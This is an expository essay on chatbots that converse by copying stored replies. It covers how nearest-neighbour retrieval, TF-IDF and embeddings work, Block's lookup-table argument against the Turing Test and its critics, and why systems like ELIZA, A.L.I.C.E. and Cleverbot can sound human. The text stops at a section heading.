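# Conversation by retrieval: whether copied replies can pass for human talk, and how nearest-neighbour baselines test language models

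## How a program can converse by finding the most similar stored message

A retrieval system is a program that converses by copying replies people have written. It stores messages that people have sent, each with a reply it received. When a new message comes in, the system finds the most similar stored message and sends back the reply to it. Ji, Lu and Li (2014), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*, built such a system from 618,104 pairs of posts and comments on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. For a post about a Spanish town of 500 people that has its own casino, their system returned the comment "If you travel to Spain, you need to spend some time there", which somebody had written under a different post.

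Studying such a simple program can show how well copied replies work in conversation. The replies are fluent, meaning natural and grammatical, because people wrote them, but they may not suit the messages they now answer. The program is also useful for studying the language models behind current chatbots, which may do much more than copy. Testing both on the same task gives some idea of how much of a language model's score could be achieved by copying alone.

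### Copying a reply and composing one

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In their university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that takes in "so long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the".

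The model learns the probabilities from text called training data. In the main stage of training, it predicts each token of that text from the tokens before it. After a wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Developers then train the model further on sample instructions with good responses, on rankings of alternative answers, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

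Suppose a user now types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" The software splits the question into tokens, replaces each token with a list of numbers and runs these lists through the model, which returns a probability for every possible next token. "Charles" gets a high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the longer text through the model again. If it picked "Charles", then "Darwin" now gets a high probability. The software repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

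A retrieval system makes one choice per reply, while a language model makes one per token, each depending on all the text before it, including its own output so far. The model can therefore put a new name into a familiar sentence, whereas a retrieval system must use a stored sentence unchanged or choose another. But language models can also reproduce long passages of their training data word for word, and how much of their output amounts to copying is disputed.

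Many current products use retrieval-augmented generation, which is easy to confuse with conversation by retrieval. Both methods search stored text, but in retrieval-augmented generation the language model writes the reply itself instead of copying a stored one. The software fetches documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to compose its answer.

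### The procedure

In its plainest form a retrieval system works like this:

1. The builders collect stored pairs. A stored pair is a message together with the reply that once followed it.
2. The program turns every stored message into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It does this once, in advance.
3. When a new message arrives, the program turns it into a vector by the same method.
4. The program compares the new vector with every stored one, using a similarity function, a rule that returns a number for how alike two texts are.
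5. The program takes the stored message with the highest score, called the nearest neighbour, and returns its reply unchanged.

The program doesn't examine the reply in any of these steps. It relies entirely on the assumption that similar messages call for the same reply. Ji and colleagues, who use this comparison as one part of their system, concede that the assumption often fails. It fails especially when the stored reply responds to some part of the old message that the new message lacks. The plain procedure also always returns a reply, because some stored message always has the highest score, however low.

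The simplest vectors are word counts. Each word in the vocabulary gets its own position in the list, and the number at that position is how often the word occurs in the message. Word order drops out, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have identical vectors. To compare two such vectors, most systems use cosine similarity:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

Here q is the vector of the new message and m is the vector of a stored one. The numerator, the dot product, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so only words present in both messages contribute. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths keeps a long message from scoring higher merely because it contains more words. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For word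 counts, it ranges from 0, when the messages share no words, to 1, when they contain the same words in the same proportions.

A program that compares messages by their word counts can avoid most of the work of searching hundreds of thousands of stored messages. Search software keeps an index that lists, for each word, the messages containing it, so the program can skip every message that has no word in common with the new one, since its score would be 0.

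### Asking when the bank closes

Take a store that holds the message "what time does the bank close" with the reply "At five". Two people write in. One asks "what time does the bank open" and the other asks "when does the bank shut". The word-count vectors are:

| Message | what | time | does | the | bank | close | open | when | shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: what time does the bank close | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
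| New: what time does the bank open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New: when does the bank shut | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The question about opening shares five of its six words with the stored message. Both vectors have length √6, so the cosine is 5 / (√6 × √6), or 0.83. The program answers "At five". The reply is fluent but wrong, and the person who asked cannot detect the error from the wording.

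The question about shutting means the same as the stored message, and "At five" is the right answer to it. But the two share only three words, "does", "the" and "bank", so their cosine is 3 / (√5 × √6), or 0.55. If the store holds nothing else, the program still gives the right reply because it has no other to choose. If the store also holds "when does the museum shut" with the reply "At six", the question shares four of its five words with that message and scores 0.80, so the program gives the museum's closing time instead of the bank's. Setting a minimum score for answering would not help, because any minimum high enough to block the wrong answer would also block the right one at 0.55.

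One obvious complaint is that "the" and "does" should not count for as much as "bank". TF-IDF weighting, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, deals with this by replacing each raw count with the product of two quantities. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin give, they are:

tf = 1 + log₁₀(count of the word in the message), or 0 if the word is absent

idf = log₁₀(N / number of messages that contain the word)

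N is the number of messages in the store. A word's idf is high if few messages contain it and 0 if they all do. In Shakespeare's 37 plays, for instance, "Romeo" occurs in only one and has an idf of 1.57, while "good" occurs in all of them and has an idf of 0.

In the bank example, suppose the store holds 10,000 messages, with "the" in 5,000 of them, "what", "time", "does" and "when" in 1,000 each, and "bank", "museum", "open", "close" and "shut" in 100 each. The weights are then about 0.3 for "the", 1 for the middle group and 2 for the rare words. The misleading match between opening and closing drops from 0.83 to 0.64, which is an improvement. But the correct match between shutting and closing also drops, from 0.55 to 0.48, and the museum message still scores higher, at 0.60. TF-IDF gives "close" and "shut" more weight as informative words, but it treats them as unrelated. People who work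 on search call this the vocabulary mismatch problem, because the person asking has to guess which words the other writer used.

### Embeddings

The usual remedy is to replace word counts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, learned so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. The idea is that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. A reader who did not know "difficult" but had met "a hard decision" and "a difficult decision", and "a hard climb" and "a difficult climb", could work out that the two words are close in meaning. A computer can learn the same pattern from a large body of text. The rest of the retrieval procedure stays the same, and usually scores matches by cosine similarity. The individual numbers, however, no longer correspond to particular words.

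Conversational systems embed whole messages in different ways. *Evorus* (2018) describes an assistant that reuses replies from old conversations. It represents each stored message as the average of its word vectors, each a list of 200 numbers. Averaging takes little computation, but it discards word order, just as counting does. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that it gives "a law book" and "a book law" the same vector. The system in *AFEC* (2022) instead passes the whole message through Sentence-BERT, a neural network that encodes sentences as lists of 768 numbers. It then finds the nearest stored message by cosine similarity. That message may have drawn many replies, and one of the system's rules for choosing among them is to take the reply that people have used most often.

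Embeddings should place "shut" and "close" near each other, which is what the second customer needed, but it is less clear that they place "open" and "close" far apart. Opposites appear in similar contexts. Water can be hot or cold, for example, and so can the weather. *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026), a university lecture, uses "hot" and "cold" to show that similarity learned from context captures relatedness of topic but can miss a reversal of meaning. "Open" and "close" likewise appear in much the same sentences about a bank. The lecture covers vectors for single words, and a network that encodes a whole sentence has more information to use, so how well it separates the two questions has to be measured for each network.

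### What a large store achieves

The bank example has only one or two stored pairs, which may be why it fails. The Weibo system gives an idea of how retrieval works with half a million more. Ji and colleagues took 422 posts and hand-labelled about 30 candidate comments for each, none of them written for that post. They counted a comment as suitable if they could not tell whether it was an original comment on the post. The top-ranked comment was suitable for about 64% of the posts.

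That figure comes from a stronger system than the five steps above. It compares the new post with the stored comments as well as the stored posts, adds several matching scores learned from data, and weights all of them using labelled examples. A version that relied on comparing the new post with the comments ranked a suitable comment first for 49% of the posts. Adding the comparison with stored posts, which is the core of the plain procedure, raised this to 57%, and the learned scores brought most of the remaining gain. The stored posts were written over two months by a fairly close circle of Chinese researchers and students in language processing and machine learning. Good matches are probably easier to find when the stored posts and test posts come from the same circle than when they come from strangers.

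Some of the failures closely resemble the bank example. One post announced that Professor Wang would teach a course on natural language processing the next semester. The system returned a comment from somebody who was jealous and hoped to attend Professor Li's course some day. Changing "Li" to "Wang" would repair the reply, but a program that only copies stored replies cannot make that change.

### The same program as a yardstick

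Researchers evaluate a language model by counting how often it gets the right answers on a test set, which is a collection of questions or other tasks with answers that people have judged correct. The test set should be unseen, meaning that the developers did not train the model on it. This is hard to ensure when a model is trained on a large part of the web, and a model that was trained on the test questions will score higher than its ability warrants.

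A score also means little without something to compare it with. Google's *Machine learning glossary* defines a baseline as a model used as a reference point for how well another, typically more complex, model performs. A retrieval baseline takes the same test as the language model but answers by copying from its store. Researchers made this kind of comparison before large language models existed. *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation* (2015) introduced a neural network that generated replies to Weibo posts word by word, and compared it with other systems, including a retrieval system holding 4.4 million pairs, mainly to see which gave better replies.

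Comparing today's language models with a retrieval baseline can help test the suspicion that they only repeat stored answers. Philosophers have long discussed an imaginary machine that converses flawlessly because its makers stored a suitable answer to everything anyone could say to it. Millière and Buckner propose treating the claim that language models are such machines as a null hypothesis, which evidence must rule out before a more generous explanation is justified. They think the evidence does rule it out. A retrieval baseline lets researchers quantify part of the suspicion by measuring how well copied replies do on a particular test, though the result depends on the stored messages and the similarity function. If the store is much smaller than the model's training data, or the function fails to distinguish opening from closing, the baseline will understate what copying could have achieved.

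## A table that holds every possible conversation

The machine that Millière and Buckner use as a null hypothesis about language models is best known from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block, a philosopher of mind, used it to argue against the Turing Test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Descartes had proposed a language test of mind three centuries earlier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites archival evidence that Turing knew of it.

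### The definition and the machine

Block began by revising the Turing test. Human judges are unreliable, since ELIZA, a 1960s program with a few simple tricks, fooled people, and a judge might also reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. He therefore replaced the judge with a definition, which he called the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. It equates conversational intelligence with the capacity to give "a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any messages. He chose the word "capacity" because somebody who is paralysed, or who prefers to play dumb, may still be able to converse. For the sake of argument, he assumed that "sensible" could be defined. The definition is behaviourist, meaning that it depends only on what a thing does or could do and ignores what goes on inside it.

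The number of sentence sequences that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because only finitely many strings of letters are short enough to type in that time. Block calls a sequence a sensible string if it reads as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense throughout. A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle write down every sensible string. To make the replies convincing, the team might write them as a particular person would, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.

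The machine that uses this list is simple. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up. Block also describes a smaller version, which arranges the conversations as a tree. At each of the judge's turns, the tree has a branch for everything the judge might type, and the programmers write a single reply for each branch.

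McDermott (2013), *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives sample entries. If a judge opens with "It's so sunny today", the machine replies "Gee, the forecast was for rain." If the judge then types "Yes, I lied", it answers "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" The second reply makes sense only after both of the judge's messages, so the table has to store it under the two together. A table that pairs single messages with single replies, like the one behind the Weibo system, would not be enough. Łupkowski's *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim* makes the same point about a similar machine, the Cosmic Gramophone, whose designer would have to record whole sequences of conversation.

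### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A table could exist that holds a sensible reply for every point in every conversation short enough to type in an hour.
2. A machine that looks up its replies in this table has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.
3. The machine is not intelligent.

It follows that the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, so the neo-Turing Test conception is false. Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. This view doesn't require intelligent beings to work the way humans do. Block would call Martians intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms turned out to be very different from ours. He claims only that one mechanism, looking up replies in a complete table, doesn't qualify.

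### Whether the table could exist

The obvious trouble with premise 1 is size. As an illustration, suppose that the judge has 10²⁰ sensible messages to choose from at every turn. Ten words with a hundred options for each would give that number. The tree needs a separate reply for every sequence of messages the judge might send, and the sequences multiply as follows:

| Judge's turns | Possible sequences (illustrative count) |
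|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ |
| 2 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 5 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 10²⁰⁰ |

Estimates for a full hour are much larger. Block considers a conversation of 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful options for each, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and estimates about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn. Fifty exchanges then give about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ sequences. (He prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, a slip that makes no difference to his argument.)

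Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because the neo-Turing Test conception is a claim about the concept of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He adds, more speculatively, that if matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible, the whole table might fit into a space the size of a human head.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, finds the same machine already sketched in a 1956 text by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. He agrees that because such a machine is conceivable, passing a Turing Test does not logically entail intelligence. But he also asks what we could conclude if a machine that somebody had actually built passed the test, and he thinks the size of the table is decisive for that question.

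Shieber's argument has a statistical part and a physical part. The statistical part lets a judge infer what a machine could do from a sample of what it does. Suppose the judge draws k sequences of messages at random from all the possible ones, and the machine responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them. Shieber shows that a machine able to handle fewer than half of all possible sequences has a probability below e^(−k/16) of doing this well. For 100 sequences that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. If the machine does this well on enough sequences, the judge can be practically certain that it could handle at least half of all possible ones. If it works by lookup, its table must have entries for at least half of them.

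Physical storage limits how long a conversation the table can cover. English carries roughly one bit of information (one yes-or-no choice) per character, so there are about 2ⁿ different stretches of English n characters long. The storage needed to cover a fixed share of them doubles with every extra character, so a table with S bits of storage can cover conversations of only about log₂ S characters.

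To find the largest possible S, Shieber supposes that the universe stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres on each side. Storing information more finely would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. He gets 10¹⁸⁴ bits and generously rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. The logarithm is then about 670, so a table that filled the universe would run out after 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk at 200 words a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a thousand orders of magnitude more, the table would last for only about 800 words, or four minutes.

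Shieber argues that the table would be too large to store even if matter were infinitely divisible. He cites work in quantum gravity according to which a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. That limit gives the universe a capacity of about 10¹²⁰ bits. By the illustrative count above, a table covering six turns would use all of them, even at one bit per reply.

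*There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) brings the time down further. A table the size of the universe would cover 36.6 seconds of conversation, ignoring the time a reply takes to arrive. Because no signal travels faster than light, a machine that has to answer during the test must be much smaller, which cuts the figure to about 27 seconds. Using the surface-area limit reduces it to about 18. A store one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would cover 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

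These figures don't affect Block's refutation of the definition, since he never claimed that anyone could build the machine. They do undermine the practical worry that a machine that passes a real test might contain a complete table. Shieber claims only to have removed one argument against the Turing Test, and accepts that another might still succeed.

Block also considered a change to the definition, suggested by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system counts as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which the resources needed multiply at every step. Block answered that anyone who adds this condition has conceded psychologism, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. Shieber agrees that the internal process matters, and he accepts a version of the condition that forbids exponential storage. Unlike Block,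 he argues that a judge can establish from conversation alone that a machine meets the condition, given a limit on the size of the universe.

### Whether the conversation would give it away

According to Premise 2, the machine has the capacity to respond to anything, which seems to conflict with a table that covers one hour. The programmers have to know the length of the test in advance, so a fairer test would run for a randomly chosen time. Block answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a Turing Test that lasted five hundred years, and that the programmers could in principle write a table long enough for a human lifetime.

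A critic may object that a person's ability to converse is unlimited apart from incidental limits such as death and fatigue, whereas the table would run out even without them. Block accepts this, but he points out that to describe the unlimited ability, the critic must separate the mechanisms for language from memory, motivation and whatever else interferes with them. A behaviourist cannot make that separation without giving up behaviourism.

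Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism, because behaviour would be enough to distinguish the machine from a person.

This objection works only if the machine's conversation differs from a person's in some way that a better table could not fix. Recent news might be one such difference, since a table written last year has no sensible replies about this morning's events. Block had already answered that someone can be intelligent without knowing about current events, and that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who had missed the last twenty-five years.

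McDermott observes that judges who compared notes could also expose the tree version by its repetition, because it always gives the same replies to the same messages. He adds that any physical system would repeat itself if somebody reset it to its original state after each test. The version that searches a list of strings picks among them at random, so it need not repeat itself.

Block can therefore meet any particular complaint about the machine's replies during the hour by having the team rewrite some entries. It is harder for him to answer the objection that the machine cannot continue past the end of its table, when a person who has talked sensibly for an hour can usually manage another minute. A longer table only postpones this difference, so Ben-Yami's position looks strongest when combined with the objection about time.

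### Whose intelligence the replies show

On premise 3, Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. One might object that by this reasoning no machine could be intelligent, because people design every machine. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be using its own intelligence, even though engineers gave it those methods, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child, not the parents. If the table machine makes a clever pun, by contrast, somebody on the team thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation.

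Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". People ordinarily judge intelligence by what somebody says and does, and he has added a requirement about how the behaviour is produced. Block answers with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, one as Black and the other as White, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. His games are brilliant, but anybody who learns his method will stop thinking him a genius, without having changed what they mean by the word. The ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that mislead because they echo somebody else's intelligence.

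Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary kind, not because other people wrote its lines, as the chess story might suggest. In a note, he says he would think it just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, with no programmers at all. He admits that he cannot say exactly what richer processing would have to include, but thinks he doesn't need to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, one could reject it without having a better definition.

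So premise 3 depends on the claim that nothing interesting goes on in the machine.

### A table made from a mind

McDermott, a computer scientist, attacks that claim. He suspects that people who find the machine obviously stupid are picturing the small program that searches the table, and comparing it with a person who can give square roots only by looking them up and so doesn't understand what they are. He calls this misplaced anthropomorphism, because it imagines a person doing the job of one part of a computer and then attributes that person's ignorance to the whole computer. He thinks we should judge the whole table instead, and that this judgment depends on how the table could have come about.

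McDermott rules out the team of writers because he considers a table written by people a recording of their minds, which cannot show what a machine without a mind could do. This reason counts against Block. If a judge converses over a text line with an actor playing Aunt Bertha, that is plainly cheating. Suppose a crowd of actors instead records, before each message arrives, a reply to every message the judge might send, and the system plays back the right one. The judge is still conversing with actors, after a short delay. The actors could work two messages ahead, or three, or prepare the entire conversation in advance, and McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops conversing with them. Block thinks there is a difference, because a person at the other end of a radio link hears the question, while the programmers who write his table never do.

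The table therefore needs another origin. McDermott assumes that cognitive science might one day produce a computer program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside the question of what her experiences feel like. The program reads a message, works out a reply from its store of beliefs, updates the beliefs and waits for the next message. It only has to run for an hour. A sufficiently patient programmer, or another program, could then transform it like this:

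1. After the instruction that reads a message, add a separate branch for each of the 10³⁶⁷ messages that might arrive.
2. Within each branch, the message and the beliefs are now fixed. Work out in advance what the program would reply and what it would believe afterwards, and replace all of that reasoning with an instruction to print the reply. If the reasoning calls for a random number, draw it now.
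3. Each branch ends by waiting for another message. Repeat the first two steps there, and keep going until every branch has used up its hour.
4. Rearrange the branches into one long list of tests, each of which says that if the judge's messages so far are such and such, the program should print a certain reply.

Suppose the original program believed that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb. Once a series of small changes has turned the program into the table, no separate record of the belief exists, but "Herb" still appears as the reply wherever the judge has asked for his name. Compilers, which turn code into instructions for a processor, routinely make small changes of this kind to speed up a program without changing its output. McDermott asks at what point in the series an intelligent program would stop being intelligent, and he finds no plausible one. The table might therefore be an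 optimised version of a mind, and if so it has whatever beliefs the original had.

He claims to have shown only that nobody can dismiss out of hand the idea that the table thinks. He concedes that his argument will not persuade people who deny that a computer could model a mind at all. But they don't need the table argument, because they already believe that any program that passed the Turing Test would be unintelligent.

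The reply's question about where intelligence disappears is weaker than it looks. Nobody can name the grain whose removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap, yet if enough grains are removed, the heap is gone. A defender of Block can also point to step 2, which moves all the reasoning out of the conversation and into the preparation. Premise 3 is about the processing that happens when the judge types a message, and at that moment nothing in the machine works out what to say.

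The defender might also deny that the original program was intelligent. Near the end of his paper, Block suggested that a computer simulating somebody's psychology would arguably not be thinking, but Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that the suggestion had gone too far.

McDermott's case still somewhat weakens the comparison with a toaster. No human wrote the replies in his table, and each one results from reasoning about the conversation in which it appears. Learning that the machine only looks up replies would show that the processing behind them happened earlier, not that it was simple.

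### A complete table and a sample

Whichever of them is right, the machine they are arguing about never has to handle a new conversation. The table already contains everything the judge could type, together with everything said before it, and a reply that suits that exact conversation. The machine doesn't need a similarity function, because the questions about when the bank opens and when it closes have separate entries, each with its own reply.

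A real retrieval system holds a sample of what people have said. Using the illustrative figure of 10²⁰ possible messages, the Weibo system has about one stored pair for every 160 trillion, counting only the first message of a conversation. The system did as well as it did because many people say much the same things. But for most messages it has no exact match, so it must treat a similar message as if it were the same one. In Block's machine, the person who wrote a reply also had the current conversation in mind, whereas in a retrieval system that person was answering somebody else.

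Block considered smaller machines. He says most people in a long Turing Test would get bored or misread things, so a machine built only to match them might manage with a few conversation trees and some tricks. McDermott objects that the tricks change what kind of program it is. Suppose the judge says his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine what it is. A complete table needs a separate set of entries for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program that stores the name in a labelled slot and copies it into the later reply needs only one set. Such a slot could also have changed Professor Li to Professor Wang in the Weibo reply. But a program with slots does more than look things up, and McDermott doubts that anyone could shrink the table much without solving hard research problems about language and knowledge.

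When a system stores only a sample of conversations, the result of a test depends heavily on who chooses the messages. Shieber describes what researchers call a cooked demo, in which the questioner keeps to topics the program is known to handle. The transcript looks impressive but is no evidence of general ability. A questioner who wants to expose a retrieval system can take a message that is probably in the store and change a word so that the old reply becomes wrong, such as "close" to "open" in the question about the bank. The retrieval system may well give the old reply anyway, whereas the complete table has an entry for the altered message.

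## Why copied replies can sound human

People who are just chatting rarely try to catch the program out by changing "close" to "open", and much of what they type is similar to something other people have typed before. A retrieval system can therefore sound human for some time without being able to handle anything new. How long depends on what people say to it, and on whether they judge its replies by how they sound or by whether they answer what was said.

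### Fluency and fit

Fluency depends only on the reply, while fit also depends on the conversation. "At five" is natural English whatever the question, but it fits some messages and not others. When Ji and colleagues labelled comments for their Weibo system, they required a fitting comment to be about the same thing as the post, logically consistent with it, and the right kind of remark. If somebody asked where a conference would take place, "New York, as I heard" was acceptable, and so was a comment asking the same question, but a request to spread the news about the conference was not.

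A fluent reply can meet two of these requirements and fail the third. One user reported after checking that a certain Wang Fengyi was not the user's maternal grandfather. The system returned "Wow, Wang Fengyi is your maternal grandfather." Another user wrote that a new phone would also come in a version for the China Mobile network, and the system returned a question about whether there would be one. Both comments are on topic and sound natural, and a reader who saw them without the posts would find nothing wrong.

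A reply can also fit the conversation without being fluent. Gangadharaiah, Narayanaswamy and Elkan (2018), in *Achieving Fluency and Coherency in Task-oriented Dialog*, trained a neural network on chats between customers and support agents. At a point where the human agent had thanked the customer for being a member, the network produced "thank , for you" and the word "member". Thanking the customer was appropriate, but the reply was ungrammatical. Copying whole replies prevents such errors, but a copied reply can be fluent and still not fit.

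### Messages that recur

To pass for human talk, copied replies must seem relevant as well as grammatical, or people will soon notice that the replies have nothing to do with what they said. Copied replies often seem relevant, partly because so many people say the same things. Wallace's *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E* gives the best-known account of this. His chat program A.L.I.C.E., first released in 1995, won the Loebner Prize in 2000 and 2001 as the most human computer entrant in an annual contest based on the Turing Test.

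The program has about 41,000 categories, each pairing a pattern with a reply. A pattern can contain a wildcard that stands for any words, so "DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS" matches "Do you know who Socrates is". The program reduces this to "WHO IS SOCRATES" and looks for a pattern that matches the shorter question. ELIZA, the 1960s program whose approach Wallace borrowed, had only about 200 categories.

Both programs match each message against patterns that people wrote by hand. They don't search logs of old conversations or compute how similar two messages are, so neither is a retrieval system in the sense used here. But thousands of people talked to A.L.I.C.E. on the web, and Wallace used the logs to decide which replies to write next. The software could flag messages that matched only a pattern with a wildcard, so that maintainers could write specific replies to the most frequent ones first.

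This worked because the messages roughly followed Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The hundredth most common message, for example, occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. In any one run of the server, people's messages activated only a few thousand of the 41,000 categories.

Suppose, as an illustration, that people send ten million different messages and that the frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly. A store of the k most common messages then covers this share of everything people send:

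share covered = (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10,000,000)

| Messages in the store | Share of incoming messages covered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 59% |
| 100,000 | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 86% |
| 4,300,000 | 95% |
| 8,500,000 | 99% |

A thousand stored replies can answer nearly half of all messages, which explains how a fairly small program can make a good first impression. After that, each tenfold increase in the store adds only about 14 percentage points. A similarity function raises coverage because one stored message can also match its close variants, though it sometimes matches a variant that needed a different reply.

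Wallace thinks people are even more predictable than this. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who estimated that a speaker has about ten sensible choices for each word, which gives 10²⁰ sentences of up to 20 words. In A.L.I.C.E.'s logs, about 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words people typed. A first word was followed by just under two different words on average, and this average fell with each later word. On those figures, the logs would contain at most about a million different ten-word openings, compared with ten billion by Pinker's estimate.

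The comparison makes the program look better than it is, because any finite log makes people look predictable. When a sentence occurs only once in the log, the log shows only one next word at each point in it, even though its writer might have chosen others. Wallace's numbers come from what people had already typed, and the next visitor may type something else.

### Talk that needs no memory

The plain retrieval procedure uses only the latest message to choose a reply. Wallace found that this usually didn't ruin a conversation, because most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning that each reply depends only on the message it answers. The main exception he gives is the answer to a question. "Yes" means nothing without the question before it, so a category in A.L.I.C.E. can also specify the program's own previous sentence. For example, if the program has just asked "Do you like movies?",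 it replies to "yes" with "What is your favorite movie?"

Wallace had used the method himself. He had no interest in sport, so as a teenager he answered "Did you see the game last night?" with "No, who won?", which works for any game. Similarly, A.L.I.C.E. answers any message that begins "I need help" by asking whether the person could phrase the request as a question. That reply works whether the person is installing Linux or has a failing marriage.

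ELIZA relied almost entirely on such replies. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT to imitate a psychotherapist, who can reasonably turn a patient's statements back into questions. The word "mother" triggered "Tell me more about your family." If someone said they needed money or love, the reply was a question about what getting it would mean to them. ELIZA also swapped pronouns, turning "my boyfriend made me come here" into "your boyfriend made you come here", and returned to an earlier topic when nothing in the input matched its rules. According to Wallace, secretaries at MIT spent hours confiding in it.

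Replies like these would fit almost anything, so they are weak evidence that the program has registered what somebody said. The program also has to keep people to subjects where stock replies work. Wallace tried about 40 opening lines on visitors, and "What is your favorite movie?" led to the longest conversations, while "What do you think caused World War I?" led to the shortest. He has lost the data, so the size of the difference is unknown.

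His claim that small talk is stateless has a similar weakness. He based it mostly on watching people talk to a program that could remember very little, and people who discover this may stop referring to anything they said earlier. Friends rely on shared history all the time when they talk. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who posted about watching the sunset in Hawaii with a glass of wine. One comment asked when the user's talk would be. That made sense to anyone who knew the trip was for a conference, but it would be baffling if copied under another person's holiday post.

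### Coverage over a whole conversation

Coverage is the share of incoming messages for which the store holds an acceptable reply. High coverage on single messages does not guarantee a convincing conversation, because a conversation gives the program many chances to fail. If coverage is c and each turn is independent of the others, the probability that n turns pass without a gap is cⁿ:

| Coverage per turn | 4 turns | 10 turns | 50 turns |
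|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% |

At 95% coverage, about 60% of ten-turn conversations contain no gap, compared with only 8% of fifty-turn conversations. Block's complete table has no gaps within the hour it covers. For a real store, under the Zipf illustration above, raising coverage from 95% to 99% means almost doubling the number of messages, from 4.3 million to 8.5 million.

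Turns are not independent. A visitor who keeps to films and the weather may never meet a gap in coverage, while one who talks about an unusual job may meet several in a row. When gaps cluster, more conversations have none. In the extreme case, 5% of visitors meet only gaps and the rest meet none, so 95% of conversations have no gaps, however long they are. But the longer people talk, the more their messages rely on what they have already said, so coverage is probably lower in the fortieth turn than in the first.

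The table is also based on the assumption that the system finds an acceptable reply whenever the store holds one, which is optimistic, as the example of the museum's closing time showed. But an unsuitable reply doesn't necessarily reveal that the speaker is a program, because people also mishear, lose interest and change the subject.

### Cleverbot's votes

Cleverbot, by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, comes much closer to conversation by retrieval than A.L.I.C.E. does. It stores what visitors to its website type, and answers a new message with something a person once typed in response to a similar one. In September 2011 it took part in a Turing test at a festival at the Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati. Thirty volunteers each typed for four minutes with an unseen partner, half with Cleverbot and half with a person. The volunteers and an audience that had followed the conversations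 on large screens then voted on how human the partners seemed. Across 1,334 votes, they rated Cleverbot 59.3% human and the people 63.3%.

A program that reuses old lines thus came within four points of real people, which is impressive. But the vote is much less informative than the number of voters suggests. There were 30 conversations with about 44 votes each, and voters who watched the same exchange were reacting to the same few lines. Only about 15 of the conversations involved Cleverbot. The real people scored 63.3%, which suggests that voters were not very good at recognising a person, and the event did not include a deliberately poor program to show how low a score could go.

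The vote also did not measure whether Cleverbot's replies were correct, or whether the messages it received were new to it. Four minutes of typing allows only a few turns, and most of the voters were spectators who could not ask their own questions.

### How the Weibo system chose

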